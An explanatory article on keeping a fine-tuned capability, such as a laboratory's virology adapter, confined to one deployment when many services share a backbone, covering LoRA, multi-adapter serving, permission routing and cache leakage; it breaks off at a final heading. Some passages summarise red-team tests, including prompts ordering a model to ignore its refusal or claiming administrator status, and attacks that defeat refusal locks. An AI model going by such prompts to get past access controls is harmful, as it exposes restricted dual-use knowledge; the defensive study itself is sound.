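# Confining fine-tuned capabilities to one deployment when models share a backbone

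## How one frozen model serves many tasks

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the network on a very large body of text. One version rarely suits every customer. A hospital and a software team want different things from a model, and a separate large model for each would cost too much. A common solution is to keep one pretrained model, called the backbone, unchanged and add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each task. Many services can then share one backbone, each with its own adapter.

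If a developer trains a new ability or habit into one adapter, can its effects reach beyond the service the adapter was meant for to other users of the same backbone, and if so, how?

A provider might train a virology adapter for one vetted laboratory and serve everyone else from the same backbone without it. The provider has reason to control who can use the new skill, because the knowledge used to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge used to make biological weapons. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) start from this dilemma in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* and argue for limiting dual-use abilities to trusted deployments. Their gold standard is a separately trained model for each group of users, with the sensitive data left out of the training of every model that should lack the skill, but they concede that training and running so many models is prohibitively expensive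 at the largest scale. Adapters on a shared backbone are one of the cheaper approximations.

A deployment here is one use of the model, with its own users, permissions and adapter. The laboratory's service and the public chat assistant are separate deployments, even if both run on the same machine at the same time.

### From full fine-tuning to small added parts

The older way to specialise a model is full fine-tuning. The developer copies the pretrained weights and trains the copy on examples of the new task, adjusting every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the pretrained weights and ΔΦ is the change. The change contains as many numbers as the model itself, so every new task produces another full-sized model. One copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, takes up about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred specialised copies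 take up about 35 terabytes.

Researchers have tried several ways of getting the same specialisation from far fewer numbers, and most of them descend from one of three designs.

Bottleneck adapters are small extra layers inside the network. Rebuffi and colleagues proposed adapter modules in 2017, and *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The module takes a layer's output, a vector of d numbers, projects it down to a much shorter vector of m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back up to d. A skip connection then adds the original vector to the result. The module has 2md + d + m parameters, and the developer sets its size by choosing m. Its weights start near zero, so it initially passes its input through almost unchanged, and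 training begins from the original network's behaviour.

Houlsby and colleagues designed their adapters for cloud services, which need to add customers' new tasks one after another without retraining for the old ones. They tested the adapters on BERT, a Google language model, with the GLUE collection of language-understanding tasks. Adapters scored 80.0 on average, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. Covering all nine tasks took 1.3 times the parameters of one BERT, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning. Adapters slow the model down because the extra layers have to run in sequence with the existing ones. When Hu and colleagues timed two adapter designs on a medium-sized GPT-2, a single short request took about 21% longer with one and 30% longer with the other, but the slowdown fell to 2 or 3% for large batches of longer inputs.

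Soft prompts don't change the inside of the network. A language model first turns each piece of text, or token, into a vector, and a soft prompt is a few extra vectors that the provider places before the user's input. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they need not match any real word. The idea comes from *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), which trained about 0.1% as many parameters as the model contained. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified the method by adding vectors only at the input. For the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. Soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on a standard benchmark at that model size but lagged behind it on smaller models.

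Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the third design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in 2021. It adds a correction to the network's existing weight matrices instead of adding layers or input vectors, and it has become the most widely used of the three. Some writers use "adapter" only for Houlsby's modules. Here the word covers any modular, parameter-efficient method, as it does in *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library of the same name.

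### LoRA in full

Most of the weights in a transformer sit in large matrices. When a vector x arrives at one of them, the network multiplies it by the matrix W and passes on the product Wx. LoRA changes this step to

y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

W stays frozen, and training adjusts only A and B. If W turns a vector of k numbers into a vector of d numbers, then A is an r × k matrix and B is a d × r matrix, where the rank r is usually far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r lets a developer change the rank without searching again for a good learning rate.

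The added term is easiest to follow from right to left. A compresses the incoming vector into r numbers, B expands those r numbers into a vector as long as the layer's normal output, and the network adds the scaled result to Wx. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero. The product BA is therefore zero before training, and the adapted model begins as an exact functional copy of the backbone. (If both matrices started at zero, neither would receive a training signal and nothing would ever change.)

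The saving is large. Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size, and the rank is 8:

- W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights.
- A holds 8 × 4,096 = 32,768, and B holds 4,096 × 8 = 32,768.
- The adapter therefore trains 65,536 numbers for this matrix, or about 0.39% of the count in W.

In general, a LoRA adapter of rank r needs r(d + k) parameters where the full matrix has d × k, so the adapter's parameter count grows in proportion to r. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this comparison with the same example sizes.

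At rank 8, the correction to this matrix depends on only eight independent directions in the input vector and can change the output along only eight. A full update could use all 4,096. Low rank therefore restricts the form of the change at each matrix but not its strength, and a model contains many such matrices, each of which can have its own pair A and B.

Developers differ over which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues limited their experiments to the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a later technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reported better results with LoRA on every matrix, especially those in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The choice of matrices and the rank determine how small an adapter is. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, an adapter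 on all the matrices has roughly 3 million parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets common in fine-tuning, but fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

### Merged and unmerged adapters

Because the product BA has the same shape as W, the provider can merge the adapter after training, which means permanently adding the correction to the weights and storing the sum, W′ = W + (α/r)BA. The merged model is exactly as large and as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues stressed this advantage over bottleneck adapters. The provider can also leave the adapter unmerged, keeping A and B as separate files and computing the two terms of the equation side by side for each request. Apart from rounding, the output is the same either way.

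Merging an adapter can be undone. *LoRA*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, describes one command that merges an adapter and keeps a record so that the user can subtract it later, and another that merges it and discards the separate matrices. While the adapter remains merged, it affects every request that uses that copy of the weights, so the server cannot leave it out of one request without first changing the weights.

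If each task needs its own adapter, a backbone can hold only one merged adapter at a time, so serving n tasks at once takes n copies of the whole model, as *CaraServe* (2024) points out. Hu and colleagues suggested subtracting one adapter and adding the next whenever the task changes. That saves memory, but the model can then serve only one task at a time.

### Many adapters in one batch

Taking turns is wasteful because a language model generates text one token at a time, and each step for a single user leaves most of the graphics processor (GPU) idle. Servers therefore group requests into batches and advance them together. For short sequences, *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that a step took 11 milliseconds with one request and 13 with 32, so a server can handle 32 users in little more time than one if their requests can share a batch.

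Unmerged adapters make such sharing possible even when the users need different adapters. For a request j that uses adapter i, the server computes

yⱼ = Wxⱼ + sᵢBᵢAᵢxⱼ

where sᵢ is that adapter's value of α/r. The expensive term, Wxⱼ, involves the same matrix for everybody, so the server handles it for the whole batch in one multiplication. It then works out the cheap second term separately, with each request's own A and B, and adds the two. A request that needs no adapter simply gets no second term. Hugging Face illustrates this with nine sentences in a single batch: three in English go through the plain backbone, three in French use a French adapter, and three in German use a German one.

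In Punica, a serving system that Chen and colleagues built, each request arrives with a prompt and an identifier for the adapter to use. Access controls around the server determine which users may send which identifier. A scheduler sends the request to a GPU that already holds the backbone. If the adapter is not there yet, the server copies it from main memory, which takes about 2 milliseconds, while the other requests continue. The new request then joins the running batch. On the same hardware, Punica handled 12 times as much work as the serving systems of its day and added about 2 milliseconds per token.

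*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) served thousands of adapters from a single GPU. The system keeps every adapter in main memory and loads onto the GPU only those the current batch needs, so the number of adapters is limited by main memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than GPU memory. Adapters in one batch can differ in rank because the system's custom code does not require them to have the same shape.

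The most obvious reason for providers to share a backbone is that it saves memory. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred specialised versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes as full copies, but about 354 gigabytes as one backbone with a hundred 35-megabyte adapters. Sharing also lowers costs, because a provider that runs every specialised model separately has to reserve GPUs even for those that hardly anybody uses, whereas rarely used adapters can stay in storage until they are needed. Switching between adapters is quick because the server moves only a small file and doesn't reload the main model. Training takes less memory too, since the training procedure stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and the backbone's weights stay frozen. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

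These savings are shrinking somewhat with newer designs. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains parallel sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. An adapter for such a model may need a separate pair of matrices for every expert. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares adapters at rank 64. For Llama 3 70B, a conventional model of 140 gigabytes, one adapter takes 1.05 gigabytes. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model of 60 gigabytes with 128 experts per layer, one adapter takes 6.18 gigabytes, about a tenth of the model's size. To handle such large adapters, InfiniLoRA moves them onto separate servers. The machines that run the backbone send intermediate results across the network, and the adapter servers return the corrections, so the calculation is still the sum of a shared term and a private one.

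### Capability and behaviour

An adapter can change a model's capabilities and its behaviour, which are easy to confuse because both changes affect the model's output. Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A behaviour is how the model usually responds, even if it could respond differently. For example, a model that answers in English by default but writes good French on request already has the capability to write French. An adapter that makes it always answer in French changes its behaviour without teaching it any French.

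The laboratory's adapter could well add a new capability and also change the model's behaviour. It adds a capability if the backbone misreads the output of the laboratory's sequencing equipment and the adapted model interprets it correctly after training on a few thousand annotated examples. Suppose those examples also consist of short answers without safety warnings, and the adapted model becomes terse and stops adding warnings. This is a change of behaviour, since the backbone could already write a short answer without a warning when a user asked for one.

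The distinction between behaviour and capability matters most in practice when a model refuses a request. The public assistant may decline a question about a dangerous virus and still be able to answer it. Huang and Singh (2026) observe in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* that most access controls for language models act on behaviour. A provider writes a rule into the instructions that precede the conversation, trains the model to comply, or filters the output, while the same parameters run for every user. Roland and colleagues similarly note that such measures restrict the output but leave the underlying capability in place, where a determined user may still reach it.

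Test scores do not always distinguish new knowledge from knowledge the model already had. If a model fails a set of virology questions before training and passes them afterwards, it may have learned the material from the new examples, or it may have known most of it already and learned only to answer in the form that scores well.

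## What it means to confine a capability

Suppose the provider tells its other customers that the virology adapter's new skill is confined to the laboratory. The provider could mean that the adapter never runs on their requests, that training it did not change the shared weights, or that the public assistant cannot do what the laboratory's model can. Huang and Singh define these as three separate claims because one can be true of a system while another is false.

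Their own system adds private experts, which are extra sub-networks, to a frozen mixture-of-experts model. The server's authorisation record determines whether a request can reach them, and nothing a user types can change this. The definitions also apply to an adapter if we substitute its matrices A and B for the private experts.

### Three claims about added parameters

Module non-participation means that the added parameters do not run for a request without authorisation to use them:

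τ = 0 ⇒ Exec(T) ∩ E_priv = ∅

Here τ is 1 for a request that may use the private modules and 0 for one that may not. T is the trace of the request's computation, Exec(T) is the set of modules that ran, and E_priv is the set of private modules. When τ is 0, Exec(T) and E_priv must have no member in common, meaning that no private module may run. A provider checks this by logging which modules run. Reading the answers isn't enough, because running the adapter and multiplying its correction by zero would give a public user the right output but still violate the condition. The guarantee also depends on trusted components around the model, such as the identity service and the routing code, and anyone who can tamper with those can defeat it.

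Training isolation concerns the shared weights. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts weights during training, and the developer gives it a list, Θ_opt, of the parameters it may adjust. For every shared parameter θ_pub, Huang and Singh require

θ_pub ∉ Θ_opt and θ_pub(after) = θ_pub(before)

Confinement does not require the gradient of a shared weight to be zero. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the training error changes as that weight changes, and the error depends on the frozen weights as well as the new ones. Take a model with one frozen weight w = 1 and one trainable correction c = 0, so that y = (w + c)x. For the input x = 1 the desired output is 2, and the error is ½(y − 2)². The gradient is (y − 2)x = −1 for both w and c, so raising either would reduce the error equally fast. But the optimiser updates only c. With a step size of 0.1, it moves c to 0.1 and leaves w at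 1.

A developer can therefore check isolation by inspecting the optimiser's list of weights and comparing a fingerprint of the shared weights before and after training, as Huang and Singh did. Checking for zero gradients is unreliable because a frozen weight can have a large gradient, and some optimisers shrink every weight on their list slightly at each step, even those with zero gradient.

Capability separation is an empirical matter. Huang and Singh measure it as

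Δ_D = E_{x∼D}[S(x, allow) − S(x, public)]

where D is a stated distribution of tasks, S is a scoring rule, "allow" is the model with its private modules and "public" is the original model without them. Δ_D is the average gain in score. A positive value indicates that the added parameters help on D, although no finite test can prove that the public model lacks the skill everywhere.

A positive Δ_D does not by itself show capability separation in the full sense, where the model can do the task with the added parameters and cannot without them. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, one adapter might raise a model's score from 25% to 45% and another might raise a model's score from 70% to 90%. Both have a Δ_D of 0.2, but only the first model seems unable to do the task without its adapter. Full separation therefore also needs a ceiling on the score without the added parameters. *Capability-Gated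 Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) sets one by requiring that accuracy on the restricted subject exceed chance by no more than a small stated tolerance. It adds a stricter condition, that a probe (a small classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal state) must also do no better than chance plus a tolerance. If the model fails the test but the probe can recover the answers, the model still has the capability and does not show it in its output.

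### Behavioural spread

None of the three claims covers how the adapter affects the laboratory's own model on unrelated questions. Behavioural spread is the change in an adapted model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to its training data. To measure it, a developer would compare the adapted model's responses to a set of such inputs with the backbone's. Applying the formula for Δ_D to those inputs gives a rough measure, but it can miss a great deal because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, and a change in tone or honesty may not affect the score.

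In practice, "unrelated" is a matter of degree. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests an adapter trained on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, on 72 probes at varying distances from that material. On harder mathematics, the adapted model kept only 44% of the frozen model's accuracy. Harder mathematics is outside the training data but related to it, so this is a case of spread to a nearby task, though still one that nobody training a model to do mathematics would have wanted.

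### The argument for confinement

The case for confinement starts from three premises:

1. Training the adapter changes no shared weight.
2. The adapter does not run in any other deployment.
3. Neither the adapter's outputs nor copies of the adapter reach another deployment.

The other deployments therefore behave as they did before. A model's response depends on its weights, any added modules running with them, and its input. Premise 1 keeps the shared weights fixed, and premise 2 keeps the new module out of the calculation. Premise 3 rules out indirect routes. Without it, the adapter's outputs could enter another deployment through a prompt, a document store or a later training set, or a server could reuse intermediate results cached while the adapter was running. Loading a copy of the adapter file elsewhere under another name would have the same effect as running the original.

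In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) give an exact version of "behave as before", which they adapt from computer security and call non-interference. They divide the training data into domains and give each user a policy listing the domains that user may access. The model satisfies non-interference if no change to the data in the other domains would alter the probability of any output for any query from that user. In the running example, this means a public user could not tell from the assistant's answers whether the provider had trained the laboratory's adapter on virus papers or cookery books.

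Premise 1 supports the conclusion only if "shared weight" includes the weights of any shared router, which is easy to overlook. In a modular model, a router often chooses which modules run. If developers train it on everybody's data, as they usually do in a mixture of experts, its choices can reveal something about the laboratory's data even while the laboratory's module is off. Tiwari and colleagues therefore treat parameter isolation and router security as separate requirements in their definition.

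The conclusion must also allow for some numerical noise. Huang and Singh found that some public answers differed between separately batched runs even though no private expert had run, and they note that batching can slightly alter the arithmetic.

Nothing in the three premises implies that the public assistant is bad at virology. If it could answer a dangerous question before the laboratory's adapter existed, it still can. The stronger conclusion, that only the laboratory's deployment has the capability, needs a further premise:

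4. The backbone lacks the capability and cannot gain it cheaply.

"Cheaply" is only meaningful relative to a stated limit on effort. Roland and colleagues set the limit at 512 text sequences from the missing subject, about half a million tokens, and measure the restricted model again after fine-tuning it on them. With far more material, they would expect partial recovery even in a model that never saw the subject in pretraining. The relevant limit also depends on who is trying to recover the capability. A member of the public can only write prompts, whereas a business customer may be able to upload training data and order its own adapter. A provider could reasonably accept premise 4 for the member of the public and reject it for the customer.

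### A two-dimensional example

An adapter can satisfy all four premises and still change the laboratory's model in ways nobody intended. Premises 1 to 3 concern the other deployments, and premise 4 concerns the backbone. None of them limits how the adapter affects the model's answers to unrelated questions from the laboratory.

A layer that handles vectors of two numbers is enough to show this. Let the frozen matrix W be the identity, which returns every vector unchanged. Add a LoRA adapter of rank 1 with A = [1 0], B = (0, 1)ᵀ and a scaling of 1. A picks out the first number of the input, and B adds it to the second number of the output, so that

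y = Wx + BAx = (x₁, x₂ + x₁)

| Input | Output with the adapter off | Output with the adapter on |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose the developer trained only on the input (1, 0) and wanted the output (1, 1). The adapter produces that output, but it also changes the output for (0.6, 0.8), which was not in the training data, because that vector's first number is not zero. The output for (0, 1) does not change because its first number is zero. With the adapter off, every output is the same as before training, so another deployment that uses only W is unaffected.

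In a real layer, the correction likewise depends on the product Ax. If B's columns are independent, the adapter leaves the layer's output unchanged only when Ax is zero. For a rank-8 adapter with independent rows in A, the input must then satisfy eight independent equations, and there is no particular reason to expect an unrelated question to do so. Low rank therefore does not limit the adapter to the inputs its developer intended, though later layers may amplify or cancel the change.

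Adapters can also learn a task well without becoming selective. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters on 17 tasks with 18 language models and recorded how each adapter moved the model's internal state. Within a task, the state moved in nearly the same direction for different inputs, with an average cosine of 0.91 between each input's movement and the common direction (1 is perfect alignment). A much simpler adapter, which adds one fixed vector at each layer whatever the input, reached a mean accuracy of 0.746, against 0.745 for LoRA at rank 8.

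An adapter of that kind adds the same vector to a virology question and a cookery question, and any difference in its effect comes from the frozen layers that follow. Gröger and colleagues tested each adapter only on its own task, so their figures don't measure how much the cookery answer would change. The figures do make it unsafe to assume that an adapter that performs well on its task has little effect on other inputs.

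### Three hard cases

Capability separation is the first definition to run into difficulty, when the backbone could already do the task. Suppose the public assistant could already interpret the laboratory's sequencing output, and the adapter only taught the laboratory's model to report the result in a standard form. Premises 1 to 3 hold, and the other deployments behave as before. The provider has confined a change in behaviour, but every deployment has the capability because it was already in the backbone. Confirming non-participation does not reveal this. In one of Huang and Singh's tests, the access control worked without a fault, yet the model scored 15.0% without the private experts and 14.4% with them.

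Now suppose a laboratory employee copies an answer into an email to an outsider. The adapter ran only for someone entitled to use it, and no weight changed, so non-participation and training isolation both still hold. Premise 3 fails if the outsider pastes the answer into the public assistant. The assistant still computes the same function, but its input now contains virology that it might not have produced by itself. If the provider later trains the backbone on that conversation, premise 1 fails too.

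An outsider who receives one copied answer does not have the capability, because they still cannot put a new question to the adapter. An employee who forwards every question and returns every answer comes close to sharing it. In the framework of Vanagas and colleagues, users who pool their outputs have access to whatever any one of them can access, and a subject must be kept from a group only if every member is barred from it. The employee is entitled to virology, so the framework does not try to keep it from the employee and outsider together. Huang and Singh's guarantee likewise does not cover authorised users who pass on outputs. Contracts and monitoring must prevent this sharing, because no arrangement of weights can.

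Merging an adapter can break confinement even when training was isolated. During training, the optimiser adjusted only A and B, so the developer can truthfully report training isolation. If the provider then merges the adapter into a separate copy that serves only the laboratory, the shared backbone is unchanged and the argument still holds. If it overwrites the copy that everyone uses, premises 1 and 2 both fail, and there is no longer a separate module whose calls the provider could log. A fingerprint taken at the end of training would not detect this change, so the provider has to check the weights it serves.

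Rounding can also remove part of an update when the provider merges it into the model. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a correction much smaller than the gap between two storable numbers usually disappears. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss on a model with 120 billion parameters. Merging their adapter in a 16-bit format kept 34% of the update's size, and merging it into a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit numbers kept 7%. The surviving part also pointed in a rather different direction from the original update. They had deliberately kept the update very small, and larger updates lose a smaller share.

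Merging an adapter into the backbone can have a modest effect on answers. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), merged and unmerged versions of the same adapters agreed on between 92.4% and 99.1% of test answers. But only 3 of the 51 pairs met the equivalence standard the researchers had set in advance, and nearly all the paper's results come from unmerged adapters. A provider that measures capability separation or behavioural spread on the unmerged adapter and then ships the merged weights has tested a slightly different model from the one it ships.

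Keeping the adapter unmerged avoids both difficulties. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a server that does this by design on a 4-bit backbone, which adds 42 megabytes and does not measurably slow text generation.

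## Keeping the adapter out of other requests

An unmerged adapter has no effect unless the server calls it. Premise 2, that the adapter does not run in any other deployment, therefore depends on the software that chooses which adapter to call for each request. If a provider serves a virology laboratory and the public from one backbone, this software must choose correctly for every request, even when requests from both are in the same batch.

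### From request to adapter

A typical server goes through five steps:

1. It checks who is asking, usually by reading a signed token that the user received at login.
2. It looks up which adapters that user may use.
3. If there are several, it selects the one that best fits the question.
4. It runs the backbone with the selected adapter, or alone if the user may use none.
5. It stores some intermediate results to save work later, and it has to decide which later requests may reuse them.

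*Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes an open-source IBM project that handles the first four steps in this order. In their example, a software engineer asks for database code. A gateway reads the engineer's role, department and clearance from the token, and a policy engine confirms that the engineer may use the engineering adapter. The gateway then finds that this adapter matches the question well (a similarity of 0.91) and sends the request to a machine that has the adapter loaded. A contractor who asks the same question gets general advice from the backbone alone. IBM claims that unauthorised users cannot reach a restricted adapter "under any circumstances", but the article reports no tests.

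The system must choose only from the adapters permitted for a request, whatever the question looks like. If it chose only by similarity to the user's text, a member of the public could get the virology adapter by writing a question that sounds like virology.

The server also needs a rule for a missing or garbled permission record. Huang and Singh grant access only if a trusted record contains the logical value "true" in the right field. They refuse access if the field is missing or contains a number, a list or even the word "true" stored as text.

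### Adapters that grant and adapters that lock

Several research systems choose adapters by permission. The simplest, *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and Van Durme), divides an organisation's documents by who may read them and trains one LoRA adapter on each group, so that each adapter inherits its group's restrictions. For each query, a retriever ranks the adapters by how closely the query resembles their documents, and the system excludes any adapters the user may not use.

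Fleshman and Van Durme tested this on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group. They gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With every adapter available, Mistral 7B had a perplexity of 1.9, which rose to 28.2 when the system withheld the adapter for the document's site. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 2.4 to 15.2. The system replaced the withheld adapter with the next best one, trained on another site, so these increases combine the loss of the right adapter with any harm from the wrong one.

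The retriever ranked the right adapter first between 69% and 81% of the time. A mistake lowers quality but doesn't breach the restriction, since forbidden adapters are never candidates. However, Fleshman and Van Durme fit the retriever on samples from every group, so a change in the restricted documents could alter which permitted adapter a public user gets. The retriever therefore falls short of non-interference, as a shared router does.

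*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025), designed for company chatbots, also selects adapters by permission and similarity. When it retrieves more than one adapter, it combines their responses using the similarity scores, so there is no router to train.

Users with access to several groups of data are harder to serve. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, compared three solutions:

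- Activate runs all the user's adapters and averages their outputs.
- Merge combines the adapters into one in advance.
- Union trains a new adapter on each combination of groups that some user may access.

They scored each method by how much accuracy on a subject fell when the server attached adapters for other subjects instead. They split SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into ten subjects. For a user of Llama 3.1 8B with access to two subjects, the drop was 0.20 with Activate, 0.18 with Merge and 0.59 with Union. Averaging and merging made the adapters interfere with one another, which hurt the authorised user's answers. Union avoids this, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each new group.

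Jayaraman and colleagues also propose an audit. An auditor sends a query as a user with access to a subject, sends the same query as a user without access, and compares the results. The difference in answer quality can be too small to be informative, and it was close to zero when the researchers divided a medical dataset into artificial clusters of similar material. Membership inference, a family of tests that estimate whether a model trained on a given text, worked better. The best of these tests distinguished the active adapter's training data from other data almost perfectly, even on the medical clusters.

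Such an audit would catch a server that attached the wrong adapter. Because it works from the model's outputs, it cannot establish module non-participation.

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) reverses the arrangement by starting with a backbone that has every feature the provider wants to sell and using each adapter to make the model refuse one of them. If a customer has paid only for mathematics, the provider attaches the adapters that block all the other paid features. During training, the researchers perturb the model's internal state in the direction most likely to break the refusal, so that the adapter learns to refuse even then. Combining several adapters at first made the model refuse everything, so the researchers scale down the adapters' combined effect at any layer where it exceeds a limit based on the strongest single adapter.

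On three models, the locked features scored zero, and scores on the unlocked features fell by at most 7 percentage points. Most of the loss came from overlap between subjects. For example, locking general knowledge on Llama 3 8B lowered its mathematics score from 0.28 to 0.22 because the general-knowledge test includes mathematics. Prompts designed to defeat the locks succeeded at most 5% of the time, whereas some attacks on an older password-based method succeeded more than 90%.

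A 5% success rate may be acceptable for a paid feature, but it would worry a provider guarding dangerous virology. The two designs also fail in opposite directions. If the server forgets to attach the laboratory's adapter, the laboratory loses its skill, but if it forgets to attach a Locket adapter, the customer gains the locked feature. Locket therefore controls behaviour and leaves the capability in weights that run for everyone. (The name has since been reused. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, call their own system LOCKET, but its adapters encode different levels of access to private data, and an authorised user needs a token to get the full version.)

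### Experts masked before routing

Huang and Singh tested premise 2 most directly, by counting which modules ran. For each token, their router scores the experts in a layer, and the layer runs those with the highest scores. To keep the private experts out, the server sets the score of every ineligible expert to minus infinity before the highest scores are selected. Suppose two public experts score 2.1 and 0.4 and a private one scores 3.5. For a public request, the server replaces the 3.5 with minus infinity, so the expert scoring 2.1 ranks first and no wording of the prompt can get the private expert selected.

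They built this into two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B received 16 private experts in each of its last two layers, with 151 million new parameters in total, and trained on 8,524 examples of using software tools. DeepSeek-V2-Lite received the same number of private experts in two late layers, with 277 million new parameters, and trained on 1,024 examples. At those layers, authorised requests use only the private experts, while unauthorised requests use only the original ones. Both kinds of request share all the other layers.

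The researchers then tried to make the Qwen model run private experts without permission. They wrote 64 scenarios in eight families. In some, the user ordered the model to ignore the refusal, claimed to be an administrator or named the private tools. In others, the permission record was missing or malformed, a batch mixed authorised and unauthorised requests, permission changed between requests, or the server offered one user's cached results to another. The scenarios produced 56 authorised events and 96 that the server should have denied, and no private expert ran in any of those 96.

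To check their logs, Huang and Singh attached separate counters to the 32 private experts. The counters recorded 11,616 inputs, the same number as the logs. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 100 test cases run without permission also triggered no private expert.

The prompt-based attacks were unlikely to succeed because of how the mask works. The test is more informative about the surrounding code, where a badly parsed record or a mixed-up batch could have let a request through. But Huang and Singh designed the attacks for their own system, and the result covers two models, each with private experts in only two layers.

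They ran a similar check on LoRA, using an adapter they had already trained on the same data. It was almost exactly the same size and covered the public experts in the same two layers of Qwen. They added a switch that was supposed to turn the adapter off for unauthorised requests. Over 200 test cases, counters on the adapter's matrices recorded 2,887,794 calls with permission. Without permission there should have been none, but the counters recorded 1,225, which is 0.042% of the first figure.

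Huang and Singh do not explain the stray calls. The switch did remove most of the adapter's benefit, since the model scored 72.0% on one test with permission and 54.7% without. But the finding shows that a provider shouldn't assume the adapter has stopped running just because the switch works. A provider could check by counting adapter calls on its own server. The finding concerns one implementation, which they added after the main experiment, and doesn't show that LoRA adapters leak in general. A server such as Punica works differently, computing each request's correction separately.

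### Gains in usefulness and mismatched outputs

Keeping the private experts out is only worthwhile if they help the people who may use them. Huang and Singh's results here were uneven:

| Model and test | Cases | Without private experts | With private experts | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, new examples of the training task | 100 | 56.0% | 61.0% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3, ToolFailBench | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% | +21.3 |
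| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, new examples of the training task | 100 | 9.0% | 36.0% | +27.0 |
| Qwen3, sealed test of tool use under constraints | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% | −0.6 |

The 5.0-point gain is weak evidence because it comes from five cases that only the private version solved, though the reverse never happened. The gains of 21.3 and 27.0 points are much stronger evidence. The researchers fixed the model and the analysis before opening the sealed test's questions, and they found practically no effect on that test. The ordinary LoRA adapter scored 55.0% on the first test and 70.7% on ToolFailBench, so private experts were little more useful on that external test. Their main advantage is that a provider can more easily verify that they are off.

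Huang and Singh also compared the public model's answers with those of the extended model when permission was denied. The two should match, since the same weights run in both. On the sealed test, the answers were identical byte for byte. But when they ran the two versions in separate batches, the outputs differed in 15 of 100 cases on the first Qwen test and in 99 of 100 on ToolFailBench. Numerical noise from batching may be the cause, since a tiny rounding difference can change one token, after which the rest of the answer diverges.

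These differences also affected the scores. On ToolFailBench, the denied version scored 54.7%, four points above the public model, although no private expert had run. The private experts therefore add 17.3 points over the denied version, compared with 21.3 over the public model. Outputs that differ from the public model's are therefore poor evidence that a private module ran.

### Why cached text carries the adapter's effect

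An adapter can affect a request without running for it. For each token, every attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's query vector with the earlier keys to weight each earlier token, then averages the values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Many servers keep the cache after a request ends so that the next request that begins with the same text doesn't have to recompute them.

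If a LoRA adapter covers the matrix that produces the keys, the key for a token with internal state x is

k = W_K x + (α/r)BAx

The cache stores only the sum of the backbone's and the adapter's contributions. If W_K is the identity in the two-dimensional example, the backbone alone would store the key (1, 0) for a token with x = (1, 0). With the rank-1 adapter on, the server stores (1, 1) instead. If a public request then reuses this entry, with the adapter off throughout, and a later token has the query vector (0, 1), the dot product of the query and the key is 1 instead of 0. If there is one other earlier token with a score of 0, the first token's share of the attention rises from 50% to 73% (leaving out the usual scaling factor).

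An adapter that doesn't change the key and value matrices has a similar effect, because it changes the states from which later layers compute their keys and values. A log of the modules that ran for the public request would not show this, so the cache needs a separate check.

vLLM, a widely used open-source server, makes this check when it looks for reusable text. As Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, explain, it divides the cache into blocks and gives each a fingerprint computed from the block's tokens, the preceding block's fingerprint and, by default, the adapter's identifier. The same text processed under two adapters gets two fingerprints, so neither adapter finds the other's blocks. Huang and Singh's server labels each cache with the permission decision and the model version and rejects a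 mismatch before the model runs.

### Reusing the cache across adapters

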